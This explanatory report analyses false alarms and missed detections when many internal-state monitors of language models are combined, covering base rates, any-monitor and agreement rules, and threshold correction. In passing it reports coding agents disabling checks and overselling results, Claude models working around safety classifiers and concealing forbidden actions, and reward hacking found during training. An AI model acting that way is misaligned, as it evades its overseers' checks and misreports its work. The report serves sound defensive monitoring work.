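# False alarms and missed detections when many internal-state monitors are combined

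## What internal-state monitors are and why rare events make false alarms dominate

An internal-state monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal computations while the model runs and scores them for an unwanted property, such as deception or help with a cyberattack. When the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alert, and a person or another program must then check whether anything is wrong. Many of these monitors need very little compute, so a developer can run a large number of them on the same traffic, some to detect different problems and some to detect the same problem in different ways.

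Every monitor raises some false alarms on harmless conversations and misses some bad ones. When many monitors run together, the number of each error depends on the rule that combines their scores into one decision. But most of the difficulty exists even with a single monitor, as it would with any detector of rare events. When almost every conversation is harmless, even a small error rate on the harmless ones can produce far more alerts than the bad ones could.

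### From activations to an alert

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. These are intermediate results between the model's input and its output, and they contain a good deal of information about the text that a simple program can extract.

The most common internal-state monitor, the probe, is a program of that sort. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, ran each one through the model and saved the activations from a layer near the middle. Then they fitted a small classifier to those activations. The simplest version, the linear probe, has one weight for each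 number in an activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products to get a score for each token. It then averages the token scores and uses a logistic function to convert the average to a prompt score between 0 and 1. If that score is above the threshold, the system treats the prompt as an attack and can step in.

A short harmful passage in a very long prompt barely changes the average score across all tokens, so Kramár and colleagues also built probes that use the highest score from any single token or short stretch of tokens.

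Probes add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same prompts, with comparable accuracy. Their findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) had already reported that simple probes could compete with strong text classifiers, including at low false positive rates. The advantage of probes is mostly their lower running cost, not access to information that the input lacks. A fixed model's activations follow from its input, so an ideal observer who could see the whole input would not need them, as Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

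Other internal-state monitors build on learned features, which are components that a second network extracts from the activations and that often match a recognisable concept. GAVEL, a system that Gao discusses, combines interpretable concepts in the activations into safety rules that an operator can configure. Other tools translate activations into ordinary text. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a model writes an explanation of an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. The explanations can be wrong, and sometimes include details that are not in the transcript. Each one also runs to hundreds of tokens, and in May 2026 Anthropic still considered it impractical to produce them for every token of a long transcript.

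Someone has to choose a threshold for every monitor, and lowering it detects more bad cases but also raises more false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. They had good reason to worry about false alarms, because a request for help with an attack can look very much like a request for help with a defence.

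A probe can rank cases well and still make a poor alarm. Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). An operator who can tolerate few false alarms must set the threshold above the scores of nearly all harmless cases, so the probe catches only the bad cases that score higher still. AUROC is a weak guide to how many do, because it averages over all pairs of bad and harmless cases.

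Gao's experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent meets hostile instructions hidden in the data its tools return, shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss every bad case at a fixed threshold. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92. Gao set its threshold beforehand, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of cases. The probe then detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the hidden instructions at least once in ten attempts. Gao's plan required 40 such cases, so the zero is not a precise estimate, but a good alarm would be very unlikely to miss all 38 by chance.

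A monitor's false positive rate depends on its traffic, so the same threshold can give a different rate when the traffic changes. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) studied probes that detect a model's text collapsing into loops. Thresholds set for 5% false alarms gave between 4.5% and 5.6% on test data, but less than 1% on text from new sources. Gao's thresholds, meant to give 10% false alarms, gave 18.7% and 20.0%. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

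### What an alert is worth

The detection rate is the share of truly bad cases that a monitor flags; the rest are misses. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are truly bad. Precision is the share of alerts that are truly bad cases. Reviewers experience precision directly because they see only the alerts.

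It is easy to hear "a 1% false positive rate" and conclude that 99 alerts in 100 are real. But the 1% is a share of the harmless cases, and the conclusion would need a share of the alerts. Getting from one to the other takes Bayes' rule, which here is only a matter of counting. Call the base rate b, the detection rate d and the false positive rate f, and suppose that N cases pass the monitor. Then bN of them are bad, and the monitor flags d × bN of those. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and it flags f × (1 − b)N of those. Precision is the real alerts divided by all the alerts, and N cancels:

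precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The same counting gives a version that is easier to do in one's head:

real alerts per false alert = (b / (1 − b)) × (d / f)

The factor d/f measures how good the monitor is, while b/(1 − b) measures how rare the bad cases are and does not change when the monitor improves.

These calculations assume an agreed alarm unit, the stretch of activity that can count as at most one alarm. It might be a token, a step in an agent's work, a conversation or a whole task, and the choice can greatly change the false positive rate. Gao considers a monitor with a 5% false positive rate per step. If errors on different steps are independent, a harmless task of n steps triggers at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five steps, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Errors in a real task are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate could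 be anywhere from 5% (if the errors always fall on the same tasks) up to n times 5%. A developer who measured only the per-step rate would not know where in this range the per-task rate falls.

### A million conversations a day

Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, and ten of them are bad. A single monitor checks every conversation. It flags 80% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

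On an average day the monitor flags 8 of the 10 bad conversations and misses 2. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless ones, which is about 10,000. Precision is 8 in 10,008, or roughly one real alert in 1,250. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take more than 800 hours a day, which would require over a hundred full-time reviewers.

This monitor has some value, because an alert raises the chance that a conversation is bad from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250, an eighty-fold increase. But bad conversations are so rare that nearly all alerts are still false alarms.

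Improving detection would hardly help. A monitor that flagged all ten bad conversations at the same false positive rate would raise precision from one in 1,250 to about one in 1,000. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise precision to one in 126. For half of the alerts to be real at the same 80% detection rate, the monitor could raise only eight false alerts among the 999,990 harmless conversations. That is a false positive rate of 0.0008%, or one in 125,000, which requires a 1,250-fold reduction.

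Operators may accept a system in which fewer than half of alerts are real. In practice, they are limited by a false-alarm budget, the number of false alerts that reviewers can handle in a given time. With a budget of 100 a day, the false positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.01%, and about one alert in 13 would be real. But raising the threshold to reach that rate also reduces detections, and Gao's probe shows that raising a threshold can eliminate them entirely.

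### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which scan a computer network's logs for signs of an attack. Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that these systems are limited much more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. He illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

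Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that produces a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, for a base rate of 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. This is twice the base rate in the example above. He calculated that even with perfect detection, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make only 66% of alarms real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share falls to 58%. Part of his point was that the share drops so little, despite the large loss of detection, because the false alarm rate dominates the result.

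He also worked backwards from what an operator might think tolerable. Grouping the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, he allowed 100 false alarms a day, a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. With at most two real intrusions to find, about 2% of the alarms would be real. Axelsson expected the security officer to have stopped caring long before that, and this was his reason for asking that at least half of the alarms be real. Even 50% struck him as generous, going by studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. He had no experiments on security staff to go by, so the number rests on an analogy. (Later research on alert fatigue, the slower or weaker response of people who have seen many false alarms, gives a better idea of what reviewers tolerate.)

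Axelsson compared this standard with published tests and found that several intrusion detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but he left open whether they would do as well outside the laboratory. He also acknowledged that his base rate was a guess and that his choice of ten records as the unit was somewhat arbitrary. The detectors he reviewed are long obsolete, but his argument doesn't depend on them and applies to any monitor, given a base rate.

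### How rare the unwanted behaviour is

For language models, a few measured rates now exist, and they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

At the high end, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study counted "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakened a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off tests, and "overselling", in which it gave the user a misleadingly good account of what it had done. A case was severe if the misconduct was blatant and persistent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight into production. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%, compared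 with 0.0% and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions.

The contrast between the two sets of sessions suggests that there is no single base rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* lists among its limitations that one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no check to evade. A language model judged the sessions from their transcripts, and its false positives could in principle account for most of a 2% result. Transluce guarded against this by having a second model argue the opposite case for every severe verdict. The near-zero figures for Transluce's own traffic are also some reassurance, since a judge that often mistook harmless sessions for severe ones would probably have done so there too.

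Anthropic's figures are much lower. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally launching helper agents with the checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one response by the model). Anthropic gave the same ceiling for attempts by Claude Opus 5 to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) reports that in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, an early version of the model took an action that it appeared to recognise as forbidden and then hid what it had done. That ceiling matches the ten in a million of the running example.

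Part of the gap between 2% and 0.01% comes from the units. Transluce counted sessions and Anthropic counted completions, and a coding session can contain many completions. If each session had 200 completions, and one completion in 10,000 contained a workaround, always in a different session, then 2% of sessions would contain one. The behaviours also differ, so this example does not reconcile the two figures, but it shows that a rate means little until its unit is specified. Anthropic's numbers also include only what its monitoring caught, so the true rates could be higher.

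The table shows how the monitor in the running example would perform on a million cases at different base rates. The last column gives the false positive rate at which half of its alerts would be real, if it still detected 80% of bad cases.

| Base rate | Bad cases | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision | False positive rate for half to be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% | 1.6% |
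| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |

The number of false alerts hardly changes with the base rate. At a base rate of 2%, the monitor does better than Axelsson's standard, and an operator might worry more about the 4,000 bad cases it misses each day. At 0.001%, the same monitor with the same threshold produces far more false alerts than its eight correct detections. So a developer looking for careless shortcuts by coding agents and one looking for deliberate concealment may need quite different arrangements, even if they use the same kind of probe.

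Test results can hide how much false alarms dominate when bad cases are rare. Researchers need many bad cases to test a monitor, so they tend to use data that contains them. On a test set in which half the cases are bad, the monitor in the running example would have a precision of 98.8%. Even without such selection, a behaviour can be far more common in tests than in real use. Using its translation tool, Anthropic found signs that Claude registered that it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

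### Four views on combining monitors

A developer with several monitors therefore needs to know how much a rule for combining them reduces false alerts and how many real detections it loses. For the rarest behaviours, false alerts need to fall by a factor of about 1,250. Supporters of the any-monitor rule would send an alert whenever at least one monitor fires, because a missed bad case can do far more harm than a wasted review. Supporters of an agreement rule would send one only when all the monitors fire, or at least k out of n, so that a false alarm requires several monitors to be wrong about the same conversation. Score fusion combines the monitors' scores into one number with one threshold, which preserves the difference between a monitor that barely fired and one that fired strongly. Others would use internal monitors only to start a cascade, a sequence of checks in which monitors that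 need few resources select conversations for a more resource-intensive check, without alerting people themselves.

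## The case for letting any monitor raise an alarm

The argument for the any-monitor rule is that developers build monitors for different harms. Suppose a developer runs one probe for help with cyberattacks, a second for deception and a third for attempts to get around permission checks. A conversation in which the model helps with an attack may trigger only the first. If the system required another probe to fire before raising an alarm, it would discard the only warning to save a reviewer a few minutes.

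In computer security, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argued in *Diversity for Security* that a system should block a program if even one antivirus engine recognises it as malware. They studied 1,599 malware samples that had attacked decoy computers in 2008, using verdicts from 32 engines on up to 30 successive days. After they excluded the six worst engines, none of the other 26 detected every sample on every day, but about a quarter of pairs did so between them, as did more than half of groups of three. Every file was malware, so the study could not measure false alarms. They suggested majority voting where false alarms were a problem.

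In *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems*, Asad and Gashi (2022) compared Snort and Suricata, two widely used programs that scan network traffic for known signs of attack. They thought running diverse detectors was a reasonable precaution for organisations that would suffer badly from an undetected attack, provided they had enough staff to handle the extra alerts.

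Internal-state monitors also seem to differ from one another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model. For each probe, they paired an honest instruction with a deceptive one, attached the same factual statements to both, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. On a test in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew, a generic probe had an AUROC of 0.37, which is worse than guessing. A probe whose instructions described lying under pressure reached 0.70. Across ten datasets, the best matched probes averaged 0.80, compared with 0.72 for the best single probe. Natarajan and colleagues picked each matched probe after seeing its results on the same dataset, which inflates that average, and an AUROC of 0.70 is still poor. But the generic probe's failure suggests that one deception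 monitor can miss what another would detect. The researchers recommend choosing probes for specific threats and suggest that combining several might work better than looking for a universal one, though they don't propose a rule for combining them.

### How misses and false alarms add up

Suppose that n monitors each have a false positive rate of p. A harmless conversation avoids an alert only if none of the monitors fires. Each one fails to fire with probability 1 − p, so if their errors are independent, all n fail to fire with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives

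combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 monitors in the running example, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%. That is about 182,000 false alerts a day, compared with 10,000 from one monitor. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take about 1,900 people working eight-hour days.

If the errors are not independent, the combined rate can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is higher). The system flags everything that any one monitor flags, so the rate is at least p, and it cannot flag more conversations than the monitors' individual counts added together, so the rate is at most np. With 20 monitors, there would be 10,000 false alerts a day if they were all wrong about the same conversations, and 200,000 if no two were ever wrong about the same one. If the errors are independent, the total is close to the upper limit, because rare errors seldom coincide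 by chance.

Snort and Suricata came close to that limit. When Asad and Gashi ran both on a university's network traffic from 31 August 2017, each program flagged around a million connections that the other did not, and they flagged only 248 in common. An any-monitor rule would therefore have produced almost exactly the sum of their alerts. The traffic had no labels, so nobody could say how many of those alerts were false.

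If all the monitors look for the same behaviour, adding more reduces misses in the same way that it increases false alarms. A bad conversation goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. With independent errors, two monitors that each miss 20% of bad conversations would together miss 4%, and three would miss 0.8%. If they all miss the same conversations, adding more monitors leaves the combined miss rate at 20%. The table applies the independent case to the running example.

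| Monitors for the same behaviour | False alerts a day | Bad conversations detected, of 10 | Extra false alerts per extra detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 19,900 | 9.6 | 6,200 |
| 3 | 29,700 | 9.92 | 31,000 |
| 4 | 39,400 | 9.984 | 152,000 |

The last column shows how much worse a miss has to be than a review for another monitor to be worthwhile. A second monitor adds about 6,200 reviews, or 520 hours of work, for each additional bad conversation it detects. The extra work is well worth it if the conversation would have led to a serious cyberattack. A fourth monitor adds 152,000 reviews per extra detection, about seven years of full-time work for one person.

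The case is stronger when the monitors detect different harms. Suppose the ten bad conversations are spread evenly over 20 harms, and only one monitor can detect each harm. A single monitor then finds an average of 0.4 bad conversations a day and raises 25,000 false alerts for each. All 20 together find eight a day, with about 22,800 false alerts for each. The number of false alerts per detection hardly changes as monitors are added, because each new monitor detects a harm that the others cannot. A developer who thinks the first monitor is worth the reviews it requires should therefore think the same of the twentieth, as long as the harms are equally common and equally serious. The obstacle is the total number of reviews, since few developers could employ 1,900 reviewers even if each detection were worth the work.

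Experiments with real detectors show a similar trade-off. In *Diversity with Intrusion Detection Systems*, Algaith, Elia and colleagues (2017) tested nine configurations of four detectors against SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into the input of a website. Alerting when either member of a pair fired raised the detection rate by around 60% on average and lowered the share of harmless requests that passed without an alarm by around 10%. Some pairs of different types, such as one detector watching the application and another watching the database, detected more attacks with no extra false alarms. But the tests had only 45 to 97 harmless requests for each website, and a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would often flag none of them. The results provide little evidence about the low false positive rates that matter when bad cases are rare.

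Adding monitors can also quickly stop improving detection. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports a test in which any of up to three classifiers could raise the alarm. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 cases, the best pair detected 48, and all three together also detected 48. Because the thresholds stayed the same, the third classifier could only add false alarms.

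### Monitors that check every step

The formula for several monitors also applies to one monitor that runs several times. Gao's example applies the any-monitor rule over time. The system flags a task if any step triggers the monitor, so a 5% false positive rate per step grows to 40% over ten independent steps.

Checking more steps of a task is less useful than adding monitors for new harms. If an agent does something bad in only one step, checking the other steps mostly creates more chances for a false alarm. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) proves that when each step carries little evidence of an attack, alerting on any step can improve detection mainly by allowing more false alarms. The result does not apply to monitors that score several steps together.

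Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how fast false alarms accumulate. In his experiment, one AI agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share, and another agent spends up to 20 rounds pressing it to reveal the secret. A probe reads the first agent's activations just before each model call (a request that ends in a reply or tool use). Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the other agent never asked for the secret. Episodes in which the agent was pressed but never gave in had a median of 23 calls. If errors were independent, about 69% of those episodes would contain at least one false alarm. The errors clustered somewhat, so the actual figure was 59%, still almost twelve times the 5% rate set per call.

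The relevant false positive rate depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm sends a single call to a reviewer, the rate per call determines the reviewer's workload. If an alarm stops the agent, the rate per episode determines how often the system interrupts harmless work. An operator who reports a false positive rate without saying whether it is per call or per episode leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

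False alarms accumulate across both monitors and steps. Suppose every conversation in the running example has ten steps, and each of 20 monitors checks every step with a 1% false positive rate. Each harmless conversation then has 200 chances to trigger an alarm. If the errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 86.6%, so the system flags about 866,000 harmless conversations a day. Without independence, the combined rate could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

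If each firing counts as a separate alert, there are about two million false alerts a day. Whether or not the monitors are independent, 200 checks with a 1% false-alarm rate produce an average of two false firings per conversation. Overlap changes only how many conversations those firings are spread across. Counting by conversation therefore gives fewer alerts, but a reviewer may have several firings to examine in each conversation.

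### Flagging the top 1% of each feature

An operator can also choose the number of alerts first and set the threshold to match. Anthropic did this while training Claude Mythos Preview. It identified learned features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It then sampled training transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. The system flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set of reference transcripts.

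With a percentile threshold, each feature flags about 1% of new transcripts, whether many of them are bad or none are, as long as they resemble the calibration set. The threshold therefore sets the review workload but doesn't indicate how many of the flagged transcripts are bad.

It also deals with multiplication over steps, because Anthropic compared the highest activation in each whole transcript with those in other transcripts. Long transcripts still have more chances to reach a high value, so they are probably over-represented among flagged transcripts. Flags from different features also add up. With 100 features, the share of flagged transcripts could be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and it would be 63% if the activations were independent.

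Anthropic's examples give the any-monitor rule some support. A feature for "strategic manipulation" flagged a transcript in which the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated in another case, where the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead. A developer who monitored only one of these concepts might have missed the other episode. These are selected successes, so they do not show how often the features missed something.

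Some features also activated for uninteresting reasons, for instance because the model was reading or writing a story about deception. Anthropic used Claude to sort the flagged transcripts into groups, discarded the uninteresting groups and reviewed only the most concerning ones by hand. Letting any feature raise a flag was practical because people did not have to read every flagged transcript, and because Anthropic was checking a sample of transcripts from training rather than all of the model's live traffic.

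### How more criteria flag more harmless people

The same problem arises when governments screen people for signs of crime. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a city of a million innocent people and a system that checks each of them against 1,000 criteria. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of meeting each criterion, and so meets five on average. An any-monitor rule would flag 99.3% of the city.

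Pollanen's system is much stricter and flags only people who meet at least 15 of its 1,000 criteria. An innocent person has about a 3 in 10³⁵ chance of meeting a given set of 15, but any 15 are enough, and there are so many possible combinations that the system flags about 226 innocent people. With 2,000 criteria and the same threshold, the average innocent person would meet ten, and the system would flag more than 80,000.

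Some people would trigger more of these false alerts than others. In another example, Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 people, with 100 criteria and a threshold of three. People in one neighbourhood are four times as likely to meet each criterion by chance, and they trigger about 23 times as many false alerts. Security professionals who use language models may also trigger more false alerts, because their harmless requests can look like attacks.

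Pollanen concludes that once data grow beyond a critical scale, adjusting the threshold cannot keep the system reliable. That seems too pessimistic for a developer who can choose how many monitors to run. In the city with 1,000 criteria, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 would reduce the expected number of false alerts to below one. But a higher threshold also misses more real targets, as Pollanen acknowledges, and so do stricter thresholds on individual monitors.

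### What stricter thresholds cost

A supporter of the any-monitor rule can reply that the 182,000 false alerts result from carelessly set thresholds. If the operator wants a combined false positive rate of at most 1%, each of the 20 monitors can have a rate of 0.05%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works however the errors overlap, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the individual rates. If the errors are independent, the Šidák correction allows each monitor a slightly higher rate of 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/20).

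A stricter threshold misses more bad conversations, and how many more depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless and bad conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. For a monitor to detect 80% of bad conversations at a 1% false positive rate, its threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average and 0.84 below the bad average. The averages are therefore 3.17 standard deviations apart. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% moves the threshold to 3.29 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is slightly above the bad average, so the monitor detects only 45% of bad conversations.

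So if each harm is visible to only one monitor, cutting false alerts back to 10,000 a day reduces the detection rate from about 80% to between 40% and 50%. With a limit of 100 false alerts a day, each monitor may raise only five, and the detection rate falls to 11%. A single monitor allowed all 100 would detect 29% of the cases of the harm it monitors.

The reply is much stronger when the monitors target the same behaviour and their errors are independent. Two such monitors, each with a false positive rate of 0.5%, would together detect about 92% of bad conversations under the same assumptions, compared with 80% for one monitor at 1%. But in that case each monitor would often detect what the other missed, whereas the argument for the any-monitor rule began with harms that only one monitor can detect.

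The loss also appears in Raghav's experiment, so it is not just a product of the bell curves. With the threshold set so that 5% of control calls raised a false alarm, his probe detected 82% of the calls in which the agent revealed the secret. When he raised the threshold until only about 5% of the episodes without a leak contained a false alarm, the probe detected 21% of the leaking calls. The bell-curve calculation predicts about 28%, which is reasonably close given that there were only 38 leaking calls.

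Setting such strict thresholds also requires a lot of harmless data. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) describes a simulation of 12 independent monitors calibrated on only two harmless series. The thresholds produced no false alarms on those two series, but on new data the monitors had individual false-alarm rates of 4% to 58% and a combined rate of 98.5%. Even a sound guarantee for each monitor does not hold for the combination, so *ReAP* (2026), a system that alerts when either of two failure monitors fires, measures its combined false-alarm rate on separate data.

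An operator can divide the budget unequally, since only the sum of the monitors' false positive rates has to stay within it. If one harm is much worse than the others, its monitor could get half of the 1% budget and detect 72% of its cases. The other 19 monitors would then share the rest, and their detection rate would fall from 45% to about 38%.

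## The case for requiring several monitors to agree

Supporters of agreement rules argue that reviewers can read only a limited number of alerts. If the reviewers in the running example can read only 100 of one monitor's roughly 10,000 daily alerts, and pick them at random, they will find one bad conversation every twelve or thirteen days on average. The monitor detects eight a day, but nobody reads most of those alerts, so the outcome is the same as if it had missed those conversations.

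If the system alerts only when a second monitor also fires, the queue can shrink to about 100 alerts, and the reviewers can read every one.

### How fast agreement removes false alarms

Suppose n monitors look for the same behaviour, each with a false positive rate of p and a detection rate of d. If their errors are independent, the chance that all of them fire on a harmless conversation is p multiplied by itself n times. The same reasoning applies to d and bad conversations, so a rule that requires all the monitors to agree has

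combined false positive rate = pⁿ

combined detection rate = dⁿ

If two monitors from the running example must both fire, the false positive rate is 0.01², or 0.01%, which leaves 100 false alerts a day instead of 10,000. The detection rate is 0.8², or 64%, so the pair catches 6.4 of the ten bad conversations instead of 8. Requiring the second monitor to fire therefore removes 99% of the false alerts and 20% of the detections. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, a single monitor with its threshold raised enough to give 100 false alerts a day would catch only 2.9 of the ten, compared with the pair's 6.4.

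False alerts fall faster than detections because p is much smaller than d. Requiring one more monitor to agree multiplies the number of real alerts per false alert by d/p, which is 80 here. One monitor gives one real alert for every 1,250 false ones, two give one for every 16, and three give about five real alerts for each false one. But three monitors catch only 5.1 of the ten bad conversations, and ten would catch about one.

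A k-of-n rule is less strict, because it sends an alert when at least k of the n monitors fire. To get its false positive rate, one adds up the chances that exactly k monitors fire, exactly k + 1, and so on up to n:

combined false positive rate = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j monitors out of n. Replacing p with d gives the detection rate. The any-monitor rule is the case k = 1, and the all-agree rule is the case k = n.

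| Rule, for monitors of the same behaviour | False alerts a day | Bad conversations detected, of 10 | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,000 | 8.0 | 0.08% |
| 2 of 2 | 100 | 6.4 | 6% |
| 2 of 3 | 298 | 9.0 | 3% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 2 of 4 | 592 | 9.7 | 1.6% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 8.2 | 67% |

Three of these rules catch more bad conversations than the single monitor and raise fewer false alarms. The 3-of-4 rule catches slightly more, with four false alerts a day, and meets Axelsson's standard that at least half of alarms be real. Probes take so little compute that running three more seems a small burden.

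The case for requiring agreement depends on the monitors making independent mistakes. If two monitors flagged exactly the same harmless conversations, requiring both to fire would still leave 10,000 false alerts. If they also missed different bad conversations, the pair would catch only six of the ten, so the operator would lose detections without reducing false alerts. A later section covers the empirical question of whether monitors that read the same model make separate mistakes.

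### Why the monitors need the same target

With 20 monitors that each look for a different harm, alerting whenever any one fires would produce 182,000 false alerts a day. Requiring two to fire would cut that to about 16,900, and requiring three would cut it to about 1,000. An operator with too many alerts might well be tempted to require agreement.

But if only one monitor can detect a particular harm, a 2-of-20 rule catches it only when an unrelated monitor happens to raise a false alarm on the same conversation. The chance that at least one of the other 19 monitors does so is about 17%. The rule would catch about 1.4 of the ten bad conversations a day, and the 3-of-20 rule would catch about one every eight days.

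Stricter thresholds would be better. If the operator kept the any-monitor rule but raised all 20 thresholds until the monitors produced the same 16,900 false alerts, they would catch about half of the bad conversations, under the bell-curve assumption.

If all 20 monitors looked for the same harm and made independent errors, the 3-of-20 rule would catch practically every bad conversation and raise the same 1,000 false alerts. So an operator who doesn't know what each monitor detects can learn little from how many fired.

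An operator can avoid this problem by requiring monitors for the same harm to agree, and raising an alert when the monitors for any one harm do. With three monitors for each of 20 harms and a 2-of-3 rule, there would be about 5,900 false alerts and nine detections a day. With four monitors per harm and a 3-of-4 rule, there would be about 80 false alerts and 8.2 detections. That would fit within a budget of 100, but it would require 80 monitors, and the four monitors for each harm would have to make errors independently of one another.

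### Dividing a false-alarm target among detectors

An agreement rule also allows each monitor a looser threshold. Martinez (2026), in *VSCOUT*, shows how to work out how loose. VSCOUT is a system for finding abnormal records in past data from factories and other processes, and it has nothing to do with language models. It compresses each record with a neural network and then applies four checks:

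- whether the record comes after a lasting shift in the data;
- whether a group of standard outlier detectors flags it;
- whether its compressed version is far from the normal average;
- whether the network rebuilds it badly from the compressed version.

VSCOUT labels a record abnormal if at least two of the four checks fire. Four checks make six pairs. If each check has a false positive rate of a, and the errors are independent, a given pair fires together on a share a² of normal records. The overall rate is therefore about 6a² (a slight overcount, because three checks sometimes fire at once). Working backwards from an overall target g, each check may have a rate of

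a = √(g / 6)

In the running example, a limit of 100 false alerts a day means g is 0.01%. Under the 2-of-4 rule, each monitor may then have a false positive rate of 0.41%, which is about 4,100 harmless conversations a day. Under the any-monitor rule, each could flag only 25. With the same bell curves as before and four monitors of the same behaviour, the higher limit per monitor would let the 2-of-4 rule catch about 9.2 of the ten bad conversations, compared with 5.6 for the any-monitor rule and 2.9 for a single monitor.

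Martinez treats the formula as a starting point. Records far from the normal average also tend to be hard to rebuild, so two of the checks often fire together, and the overall rate has to be measured on normal data. The experiments suggest that this measurement is needed. Martinez set those two checks to a 5% false-alarm rate each and ran VSCOUT on simulated data with no abnormal records. If all four checks had run at 5% with independent errors, the 2-of-4 rule would have flagged about 1.4% of records, but it flagged between 2.9% and 5.3%. Overlap between the checks probably explains some of the excess. The group of outlier detectors may also contribute, because it fires whenever any of its members does and so may have had a rate above 5%.

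### GAVEL's rules

Requiring monitors with different targets to agree can be useful if each detects a necessary part of the same harm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues built a system on this principle in *GAVEL* (2026). They trained a small classifier to recognise 23 concepts in a model's activations, including making a threat, building trust and discussing taxation. For each concept, they used 300 short examples written by GPT-4.1. They instructed the monitored model to think about the concept while revising each example, and recorded its activations as it did.

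An operator then joins the concepts into logical rules. The rule for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information) is:

creating content AND (telling someone to click or enter something OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information)

The rule for detecting a scam in which the model poses as a tax authority requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. Either alone is a poor reason for an alert, since many people ask about their taxes and many stories contain threats. In the experiments, a concept counted as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation, so the threat and the mention of tax did not have to appear at the same point.

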